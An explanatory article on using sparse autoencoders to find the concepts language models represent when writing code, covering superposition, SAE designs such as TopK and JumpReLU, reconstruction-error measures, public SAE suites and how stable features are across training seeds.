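# Sparse autoencoders for identifying the concepts language models use when they write code

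## Features, concepts and what it means for a model to use one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list. People can often name these patterns. For example, one may appear whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and another whenever code is unsafe. Since about 2023, SAEs have been among the most common tools in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings.

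Researchers have also applied SAEs to code because language models write a great deal of software. They want to know whether a model internally represents concepts that programmers use, such as a loop counter, a buffer or a security flaw, and whether those representations affect the code it writes. Code suits this research because a program analyser can often determine what a variable does without human judgment, and a test suite can check whether the program works, while there are no comparable tools for concepts such as sadness or irony.

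### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. It first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Most current models are transformers. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes how transformers refine these vectors through many layers, each with two parts. The attention part compares a token with the tokens around it and mixes in information from those that match. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), projects the token's vector into a larger space, applies a non-linear function there, and projects the result back down.

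Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector, so a layer turns the vector *h* into *h* + (attention output) + (MLP output). This running vector is called the residual stream. Each token has one, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, typically a few thousand numbers long. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream because it carries what one layer passes to the next. *Talking Heads* found that, in two language models, earlier layers write information into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read it from there.

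To write code, the model converts the final vector of the last token into a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A ten-line function may take a hundred such rounds. During this phase, called inference, the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) stay fixed, so anything that changes inside the model between the third line of a function and the fourth must be in the activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies the same distinction to anything one might call a machine's belief. He says that what is active at a given moment is in the activations, while what the system could activate but hasn't is in the weights.

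### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons, meaning single units of the MLP's larger space, stand for more than one thing, which is called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that reacts to the name of a city in one text, a date in another and program code in a third. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) judged neurons with a single meaning to be rare in large language models. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to have a single meaning. An MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which somewhat favors lining meanings up with neurons. The residual stream has no such step, so one could in principle scramble its coordinates, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically.

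Elhage and colleagues explained polysemanticity with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. Their toy network had to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

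This arrangement causes interference between properties. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. The network can tolerate or filter out that much interference as long as few properties are present together. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more directions than the plane. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in *n* dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*.

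Programming seems a natural place for superposition, since most lines of code involve no buffer, password or loop counter. But this argument only makes the idea plausible, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

### Directions in activation space

Superposition comes with an assumption about format, the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form, an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly the corresponding property is present:

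activation = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

Here *a*₁ is the direction for the first property, *z*₁ is its strength on this token, and nearly all the strengths are zero. The idea predates current language models. In word vectors of the early 2010s, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, show something similar in an image network. Adding the network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gives roughly its vector for a picture of both, whereas adding the pixels of the two pictures does not give the pixels of the combined picture.

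The hypothesis combines at least two claims, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates. Linear representation is the claim that an activation is the sum above. Linear accessibility is the claim that each strength can be recovered with a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Both can hold even when the direction that writes a property differs from the direction that reads it. Suppose a model writes "this variable keeps the best value" along (1, 0) and "this line is inside a loop" along (0.6, 0.8). Reading the first property along its own direction also picks up 0.6 of the loop signal. Reading along (1, −0.75), where the model writes neither property, gives 1 for the variable and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the loop.

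Making properties linearly accessible also takes more dimensions. If at most *k* of *m* properties are present at once, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions suffice when any decoding method is allowed. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, and that about *k*² log *m* are enough. The total number of properties can still be exponential in the number of dimensions. But doubling the number present on one token roughly quadruples the dimensions required, which matters for code because a line can involve quite a few properties at once.

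Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat the hypothesis as a family of claims. A direction added to an activation and a direction used to read from it can both be lists of *d* numbers, but they change differently when we change the coordinates of the space, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. They also note that some models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, which takes two dimensions and so can't be captured by a single direction.

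In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derived predictions from the hypothesis about what SAEs of different sizes should find. Those predictions largely held in two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors but do not write code. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) maintains that the field has no accepted theory of how these models organise meaning. The hypothesis is a reasonable working assumption, but SAEs are built on it, so a neat decomposition is weak evidence for it.

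### Features, concepts and propositions

The word "feature" is confusing because papers use it for different things. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions (any function of the input, any property people can understand, any property that a large enough network would devote a neuron to) and did not commit to one. Garg and colleagues use the word for a property that a text has whether or not any model exists. In work with SAEs, it usually means one unit of the trained SAE, which has a strength on each token and a direction in activation space. Many papers call such a unit a latent.

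An SAE feature is a unit that an algorithm found, identified by a number rather than a name. A concept is a property that people define independently of the model, such as "this variable counts the passes through a loop". Experiments are needed to establish whether a given feature matches a given concept. The SAE may have no unit for a concept that people define, or a unit may track a distinction that matters to how the model works but that people have no word for. *Xeno-Interpretability* treats the second possibility as a research question of its own.

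Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions, which matters for claims about security. A concept is a component of thought, like *cat* or *plus*, and a proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false. "Buffer" is a concept, while "this code is unsafe" is a proposition. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to determine which proposition the model represents. Chalmers gives the example that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". He allows that some features may correspond to whole propositions, such as one that researchers described as encoding that some code is unsafe.

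Even then, the model's attitude toward the concept is unclear. If a feature is active on code with a security hole, the model might be detecting that the code is unsafe, aiming to write unsafe code, or just processing the kind of text found in discussions of security. The label "unsafe code" fits all three, but they call for quite different responses from the people responsible for the model.

### Recoverable, isolated, used

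Philosophers have long asked when an internal state represents something. According to Chalmers, many theories rely on information (the state correlates with the thing), use (the state drives behaviour directed at the thing), or both. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these into criteria for language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises them as requiring that the activations bear information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task. SAEs call for a further criterion, between information and use, because their main appeal is the prospect of capturing each concept in a single feature.

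That makes three claims about a concept, and reports of a "feature for X" often run them together:

- The concept is recoverable if a classifier can read it from the activations.
- It is isolated if one feature, or a few, track it closely and track little else.
- The model uses it if changing its representation changes the generated code in the expected way, and does so more than a random change would.

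A concept isolated in a single feature is always recoverable, since that feature serves as the classifier, but a recoverable concept may be spread over hundreds of features. Isolation is also separate from use, since a model could rely on a concept that no single feature captures, as when it represents the weekdays as a circle. It could also contain a feature that captures a concept cleanly but has no effect on what it writes.

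A short function shows what each claim would take.

```python
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for x in items:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The variable `best` always holds the largest value so far. Researchers in the psychology of programming call such a variable a most-wanted holder, and *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev et al., 2026) adopts the term in its study of language models. The role depends on the variable's behaviour. Renaming the variable preserves the role, as does changing `>` to `<` to find the smallest item instead. Deleting the `if` line so that `best = x` runs on every pass removes the role, because the variable then holds only the latest value.

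To show that the concept is recoverable, researchers would train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict a labelled concept from the model's activations. They would collect many functions with such a variable and many similar ones without, train the probe on some, and test it on the others. A high score is not enough, because it may only reflect that programmers like to call these variables `best` or `max`, or that an `if` with a comparison tends to be nearby. The score should therefore stay high when the variable is renamed `v7` and fall when the `if` line is removed. It should also beat the score of a classifier that has only the text of the program and no access to the model. It also matters where in the text the activations are measured. These models process text from left to right, so at the first `best`, in line two, the model has not yet processed the code that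 shows what the variable will do.

The test for isolation uses a single feature instead of the probe. In code that was not used to choose it, the feature should be active on most variables that keep a best value and inactive on nearly everything else. Both conditions need checking, because a feature that is active on every comparison would be active on `best` each time without being specific to best values. A feature that is active only on the word `max` would produce few false positives but miss the function above entirely. A researcher who looks only at the examples on which a feature is strongest can easily overlook either problem.

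Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations or weights and measuring the effect on the output. Chalmers gives an example from outside programming. Kenneth Li and colleagues taught a network to play the board game Othello, and a probe could identify from its activations which squares held black tiles. Critics of probing point out that such correlations are easy to find. But when researchers altered the activations so that a black tile read as a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, which is far better evidence than the correlation alone that it was relying on its record of the position.

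The equivalent experiment for `largest` would let the model write up to the `for` line, weaken the direction for "keeps the best value", and examine the code it writes next. If the model uses the concept, it should tend to lose the conditional update, perhaps writing a bare `best = x`, while the rest of the function stays intact. Strengthening the same direction in a function that lacks the update should tend to produce one. Each result needs a comparison with an equally large push in a random direction, because a large enough push in any direction will spoil the code, and spoiled code will also lack a most-wanted holder.

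Whether the code passes the tests is a separate measurement. A model that writes `return max(items)` has solved the task without a variable of this kind in its own code. An experimenter who counts only correct programs would therefore miss that the intervention had worked, and one who counts only variable roles could mistake a correct alternative for damage.

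## How a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features

If the linear representation hypothesis holds, an activation is a sum of directions with different strengths, but a researcher observes only the sum. An SAE estimates the directions and their strengths from a large collection of activations, without labels for what the text was about. The researcher decides in advance how many directions the SAE may use.

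### Encoder, decoder and loss

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Classic autoencoders have a narrow middle layer, so they have to compress the input. In an SAE, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, the middle layer can be wider than the input, but only a few of its units can be active for any one input. For language models, the layer is commonly 8 to 64 times wider than the input. This design rests on the intuition that all the text on the internet involves an enormous number of concepts, while a single sentence involves few.

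The first half of the network, the encoder, turns an activation *h* into *m* strengths, one for each feature:

*z* = σ(*Wh* + *b*)

The matrix *W* has one row per feature. Multiplying *W* by the activation *h* gives each feature a score, which is the dot product of its row with *h* (the sum of the products of matching entries). The bias *b* raises or lowers each score by a fixed amount, and σ then sets most of the scores to zero. The function σ is usually called an "activation function", but "activation" here means the SAE's input, *h*.

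The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

*ĥ* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ + *c*

The vectors *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are the feature directions, which together form the dictionary, and *c* is a vector that is the same for every token. Each feature has a row in the encoder, used to compute how active the feature is, and a direction in the decoder, used to reconstruct the activation. The row and the direction can differ. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set them equal at the start of training and then let them diverge.

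The early SAEs for language models use ReLU as σ, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training minimises this loss:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between each entry of the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the features' total strength. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with no such penalty could rebuild its inputs without separating anything meaningful. When λ is small, the copy is accurate but uses too many features to interpret. Raising λ reduces the number of active features but loses information.

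To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a lot of text, record the activations at one place in the network, and adjust the SAE's parameters until the average loss levels off. The language model's own weights don't change. The loss doesn't refer to programming or any other subject. If a feature ends up tracking loop counters, that is because a direction for loop counters helped the SAE rebuild many activations with few active features.

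An SAE can lower the L1 penalty without changing its copy of the activation by doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving the feature's strength. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every direction at length one or by including the length in the penalty. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a strength of 1 in one SAE need not be the same size of change as a strength of 1 in another.

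### Shrinkage in a two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have only two entries and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions and no constant vector. The activation (3, 4) is five times the third direction, so a good SAE should give the third feature a strength of 5 and the other two a strength of 0.

The scores are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. All are positive, so plain ReLU keeps all of them, and the decoder outputs

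3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8),

which is twice the activation. The directions overlap, and the SAE has counted the same content twice.

Adding a bias of −4.5 to every feature's score removes the two unwanted features. The scores become −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and ReLU leaves only the third. The SAE has found the right feature, but the bias has also cut that feature's score from 5 to 0.5. The copy is therefore 0.5(0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), a tenth of the right length, an error called shrinkage.

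The L1 penalty also lowers feature strengths. With only the third feature active, at strength *z*, the loss is (5 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 5 − λ/2. For λ = 9, the best strength is 0.5, the same as above. This λ is exaggerated, but any positive λ makes the best strength smaller than the true one.

Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for shrinkage, in which the encoder gives features strengths that are too low. They kept the decoder and the set of active features fixed and searched for the strengths that would best reconstruct each activation. In ReLU SAEs, these strengths were on average higher than the encoder's. Using them made the reconstructions more accurate, but still less accurate than those of a better design, so shrinkage was not the only problem with ReLU.

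### Thresholds and quotas

JumpReLU keeps a score in full if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero, so filtering out weak features no longer reduces the strength of the active ones. With θ = 4.5, the scores 3 and 4 become 0, 5 stays 5, and the copy is exactly (3, 4).

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined this function with a penalty on the number of active features, called L0, instead of the sum of their strengths. The L0 penalty is the same whether an active feature has strength 1 or 100, so it doesn't push the strengths of active features down. But it is hard to train with, because a small change to a threshold usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so the penalty's gradient doesn't show which way to move the threshold. They therefore used a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope in a narrow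 band around the threshold, so that scores within the band provide a signal for moving it.

TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. In the example, setting *k* = 1 keeps the 5 and rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that TopK's copies were at least as good as ReLU's, with about 50 active features instead of about 150.

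It is less clear whether TopK or JumpReLU is better. Gao and colleagues, who brought TopK to language models, found it best overall among the methods they compared, including a close relative of JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced JumpReLU SAEs, found theirs more accurate than TopK at equal sparsity on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The groups used different models and training procedures, and each presumably knew its own method best.

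TopK's fixed quota gives every token the same number of active features, though a closing bracket may need few and a dense comparison many. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the quota to a whole batch of tokens instead. For 1,000 tokens and *k* = 50, it keeps the 50,000 largest scores wherever they occur, so one token might have 20 active features and another 120. When the SAE is in use, however, a token's features shouldn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how to avoid this by replacing the quota after training with a single fixed threshold for all features. He et al. do something similar with TopK. Many SAEs trained with a quota therefore work like JumpReLU when researchers use them to examine code.

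BatchTopK rebuilds activations better than TopK, but Lamsiyah and colleagues describe its results against JumpReLU as mixed on how well the language model predicts text using the rebuilt activations. The original BatchTopK experiments did not directly test whether people could interpret the features.

### Interference

Changing σ can prevent shrinkage, but overlap between features is harder to deal with. The activation (5, 4), for example, is five times the third direction plus twice the first: (3, 4) + (2, 0). The scores are 5, 4 and 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only the third feature and outputs 6.2(0.6, 0.8) = (3.72, 4.96). The error is (1.28, −0.96), for a squared error of 1.6384 + 0.9216 = 2.56.

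With only one slot, this copy misses the first feature. It also puts the third feature at 6.2 instead of its true strength of 5, because the first direction overlaps with the third and adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to its score. Training doesn't correct this, because the loss is lower at 6.2 than at 5, where the error would be (2, 0), with a square of 4.

Keeping a second feature increases the error if the encoder stays the same. TopK with *k* = 2 keeps the scores 6.2 and 5, and the copy becomes (8.72, 4.96), with a squared error of 14.76. Changing the encoder can fix this. If it scores the three features by taking dot products of the activation with (1, −0.75), (−4/3, 1) and (0, 1.25), respectively, the scores are 2, about −2.67 and 5. TopK with *k* = 2 then keeps the 2 and the 5, and the copy is exact.

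But in two dimensions, a reading direction that gives zero for one of the other features cannot also give zero for the remaining one. If the activation is (0, 4), which contains only the second feature, the new encoder scores the third feature at 5 and the second at 4, so top-1 picks the wrong feature. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, where the overlaps are much smaller but do not disappear. Lamsiyah and colleagues also mention that the encoder is fast because it computes all strengths in one pass, with the same weights for every input, but that searching for the best strengths for each activation separately can do better.

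### Nested dictionaries

Large dictionaries have problems that none of these rules was designed to solve. A broad feature can break up into several narrow ones (feature splitting), or a narrow feature can take over some of the cases that a broad one should cover (feature absorption). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses them by training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. If the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, then the first 1,000 features have to rebuild the activation on their own, the first 4,000 have to do it as well, and so do all 16,000. The loss adds up the errors:

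loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*₁₀₀₀‖² + ‖*h* − *ĥ*₄₀₀₀‖² + ‖*h* − *ĥ*₁₆₀₀₀‖²

where *ĥ*₁₀₀₀ is the copy that uses only the first 1,000 features. Early features thus have to be broadly useful, and later ones can add detail. On code, one might hope for an early feature that covers loops and a later one that covers loop counters. Nesting is compatible with the rules above. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), for instance, combines it with BatchTopK.

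Nesting can distort the strength assigned to a feature. Suppose the third feature of the example comes first in the order and the first feature second, and the activation is again (5, 4). The third feature alone rebuilds the activation best at strength 6.2, but the two features together rebuild it exactly only when the third is at 5. The summed loss is lowest when the third is at about 5.7, which is not the best strength for either reconstruction.

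*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs as best or close to best on several tests of feature quality, including the removal of a chosen concept. It adds that nesting does not guarantee that another training run will produce the same useful features.

### Measuring the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is *e* = *h* − *ĥ*, and the simplest way to measure it is by size. Researchers report the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains or leaves unexplained, but definitions of this share vary. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, divide the variance of the error by the variance of the activations. The definition used by He and colleagues divides the squared length of the error by the squared length of the activation, which for the top-1 copy of (5, 4) gives 2.56/41, or about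 6% unexplained. If all activations share a large constant part, this second definition gives a lower unexplained share, because a constant is easy to reconstruct.

The size of the missing part doesn't show whether it mattered. An SAE could lose a small component that the model uses to choose which variable to update and still explain nearly all the variance. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with the SAE's copy, let the later layers continue from there, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They usually measure this with cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. When He and colleagues tested one of the larger Llama Scope SAEs in the middle of the network, this loss rose by 0.162. If they used natural logarithms, as is customary, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct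 tokens fell by about 15%.

Many papers convert the damage into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the copy − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

"Loss with zeros" means the loss after replacing the whole activation with zeros. This raises the loss so much that almost any copy scores well by comparison. If the normal loss is 2, and it rises to 12 with zeros and to 2.2 with the copy, the SAE scores 98%. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on this measure. They also found that GPT-4 with the copy in place predicted about as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The second figure is more informative for explaining how a strong model writes code, since much of what separates it from weaker models may be in the part the SAE failed to rebuild.

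Engels and colleagues, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, used a linear formula to predict a large portion of an SAE's reconstruction error from the activation. The error is therefore not pure noise, which suggests that SAEs miss features they could in principle have learned.

The error also matters when researchers edit a feature. Suppose they want to switch off the third feature in (5, 4), using the top-1 SAE. If they feed the edited copy to the model, it receives (0, 0), and the first feature, which the SAE had missed, is gone too. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the original error back, which amounts to changing the activation only by the feature's own contribution:

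(5, 4) − 6.2(0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96)

Keeping the error preserves what the SAE missed, so the activation stays the same if no feature is edited. But it cannot correct a feature strength that the SAE got wrong, which is why the remainder here differs from the correct value, (2, 0).

A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the dictionary is the right one. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could keep a separate feature for every possible activation and rebuild everything perfectly with *k* = 1, but explain nothing. A milder version of this problem arises whenever different dictionaries rebuild the same activations about equally well.

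### What researchers choose before training

An SAE breaks down activations from one place in one model, so researchers must first choose that place. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they expected a late layer to contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. Anthropic used the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Within a layer, researchers can use the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output. He and colleagues found that SAEs reconstructed the residual stream most accurately. They conjecture that several layers often build up a feature jointly, so each component's output contains only a fragment of it.

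A larger dictionary lowers the error, and Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. But a large dictionary requires many weights. An SAE with 128K features on Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, contains about a billion weights, and it covers only one site in one layer of a model with eight billion. Many features may also be dead, meaning that they never activate. In an Anthropic SAE with 34 million features, only 12 million were ever active. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in Gao and colleagues' experiments were dead. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE with the matched starting directions and an extra loss term that trains dead features to rebuild the remaining error.

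Even an SAE with tens of millions of features misses some concepts that the model represents. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but that same Anthropic SAE had features for only about 60% of them. A little-used programming library could well lack a feature too, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the library.

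The number of active features per token, *k*, is usually between 10 and 150. In Gao and colleagues' tests on the small model GPT-2, raising *k* made features harder to describe as simple patterns of tokens, but made single features better at predicting labelled properties of a text. Both trends reversed when *k* came close to the number of dimensions in the activation. Features became easier to describe because many were active on a large share of all tokens. The value of *k* is also hard to change after training, because a TopK SAE improves a little if it keeps slightly more features than it did in training but gets considerably worse if it keeps many more.

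Nobody knows the right *k* for a line of Python, but researchers can test how much the choice matters on artificial data, where they know the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which TopK recovered 98.4% of 128 known features at *k* = 20 and 23.4% at *k* = 50.

The subject and length of the training passages limit which concepts can appear. Gao et al. trained on passages of 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. In code, 64 tokens is perhaps five or ten lines, usually too few to contain both a function call and the function's definition. He et al. used passages of 1,024 tokens. When they applied their SAEs to documents of 8,192 tokens, the error near the end was 12% higher than on the training data.

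### The public suites

Training SAEs for every layer of a model costs more than most university groups can spend, so much of the research relies on suites released by companies and large laboratories. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers Google's Gemma 2 models. It was followed by *Llama Scope* (He and colleagues), whose 256 SAEs include transcoders, a related tool that predicts an MLP's output from its input. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the Google suite to the Gemma 3 family. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team at Alibaba, 2026) covers seven models with two sets of SAEs each, for a total of 544 SAEs, judging by the number of layers.

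| Suite | Models | Sites | Features per SAE | Sparsity rule | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; some layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU | Proprietary |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 32K and 128K | TopK, then a threshold | SlimPajama, including GitHub code |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16K, 65K and 262K, among others | JumpReLU with nested dictionaries | Proprietary |
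| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | TopK, *k* = 50 or 100 | In-house pretraining data |

For studies of code, the weak point of these suites is their training text (last column). He and colleagues kept the subsets of SlimPajama, including GitHub, in their original proportions, but they don't state them. The text used for the other three suites is not public, so outsiders can't check how much code it contains, in which languages, or whether any of it is insecure. If a search for a security feature in one of these suites fails, the model may lack such a feature, or the SAE may have been trained on too few examples. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a suite for Qwen3 trained on FineWeb-Edu, which is openly available. That makes the training easier to reproduce, but FineWeb-Edu consists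 of educational web pages, not code repositories.

The suites also differ in the version of the model they cover. People who use a coding assistant talk to an instruction-tuned model, one with further training to follow requests. *Qwen-Scope* covers the instruction-tuned version of only one of its seven models. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for both versions of every size, according to Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*. SAEs trained on a base model may still work acceptably on the instruction-tuned version. He and colleagues applied their SAEs for the base version of Llama to the instruction-tuned one, on real chat conversations, and found no significant deterioration except at the last layer. In one middle layer, the SAE damaged the model's predictions less than it did in the base model (0.090 against 0.162). They cautiously suggest that this is because the conversations were less demanding,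 and conversations are an easy test for SAEs intended for long source files.

Users of a suite still have to pick one SAE from many. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a residual-stream SAE with 262K features, 30 to 60 of them active at a time, as a sensible default for most people who want to connect features with a behaviour or steer the model. A study of code that uses this default should still check whether its result holds with a different dictionary.

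### SAEs for a single subject

One way to improve coverage is to train the whole dictionary on one subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens), and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity, and the language model predicted text better when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. The remaining error was smaller and harder to predict linearly from the activation, as one would expect if the SAEs had missed fewer features.

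The medical SAEs also had different features, including ones for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the ear. The Gemma Scope features that O'Neill and colleagues list for comparison include ones for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". A language model could predict well from a short description where either sort of feature would be active, scoring 1.00 for mononucleosis and 0.98 for "often". A high score shows that the description fits the feature, but not that the feature is useful to a doctor or a programmer.

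O'Neill and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. An error with little linear structure is compatible with a complete dictionary, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the dictionary's features. They also trained on 49 million of their roughly 50 million tokens, which left little separate text for testing. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that differences in training data can easily be mistaken for differences in method.

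Even so, the basic gain is plausible, and the approach should carry over to code. O'Neill and colleagues cite a related finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on general text had no features for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data did. An SAE trained only on source code might likewise find features for kinds of bugs that a general dictionary has no room for. But it would represent English poorly, and much of what a coding assistant processes is English, including the request, the comments and the error messages. It could reconstruct activations on code well but fail to capture what the user asked for.

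## Tests of whether the features belong to the model or to the dictionary

Reconstruction error can't show whether a feature belongs to the model, so researchers need other tests. If the features come from the model, an SAE should find the same ones after an arbitrary change to its setup, such as different random starting weights or a larger dictionary. The SAE should also do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Researchers have run these tests mostly on general text, but the results matter for any claim that a model "has a feature" for a programming concept.

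### Different random seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. The numbering of features is arbitrary, so an algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

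Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs trained on the same model and data, but with different random seeds, learn the same features. Only 42% of the features matched between two SAEs, and 30% matched for SAEs with 131K features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more features were active per token, and rose with longer training.

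Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active (a score of 0.865 out of 1). The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words. A search for a feature that tracks database queries built from user input could likewise succeed with one seed and fail with another.

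Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a feature of one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the other 95. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42%, because the model and the dictionary were different and the matching used only decoder directions. More training didn't eliminate unstable features in this experiment either, as their share levelled off at about 8% with up to 10 billion training tokens.

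Stability also depended on the sparsity rule. At a similar sparsity, 81% of features in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. JumpReLU was between the two on stability and explained nearly as much variance as TopK.

The unstable features also contributed less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and this still did much less damage to both. Unstable features were more often tied to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. This suggests that a feature for a fragment of a variable name is less likely to reappear than one for a grammatical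 construction. However, these SAEs were trained on web text, so the proportions could differ for code.

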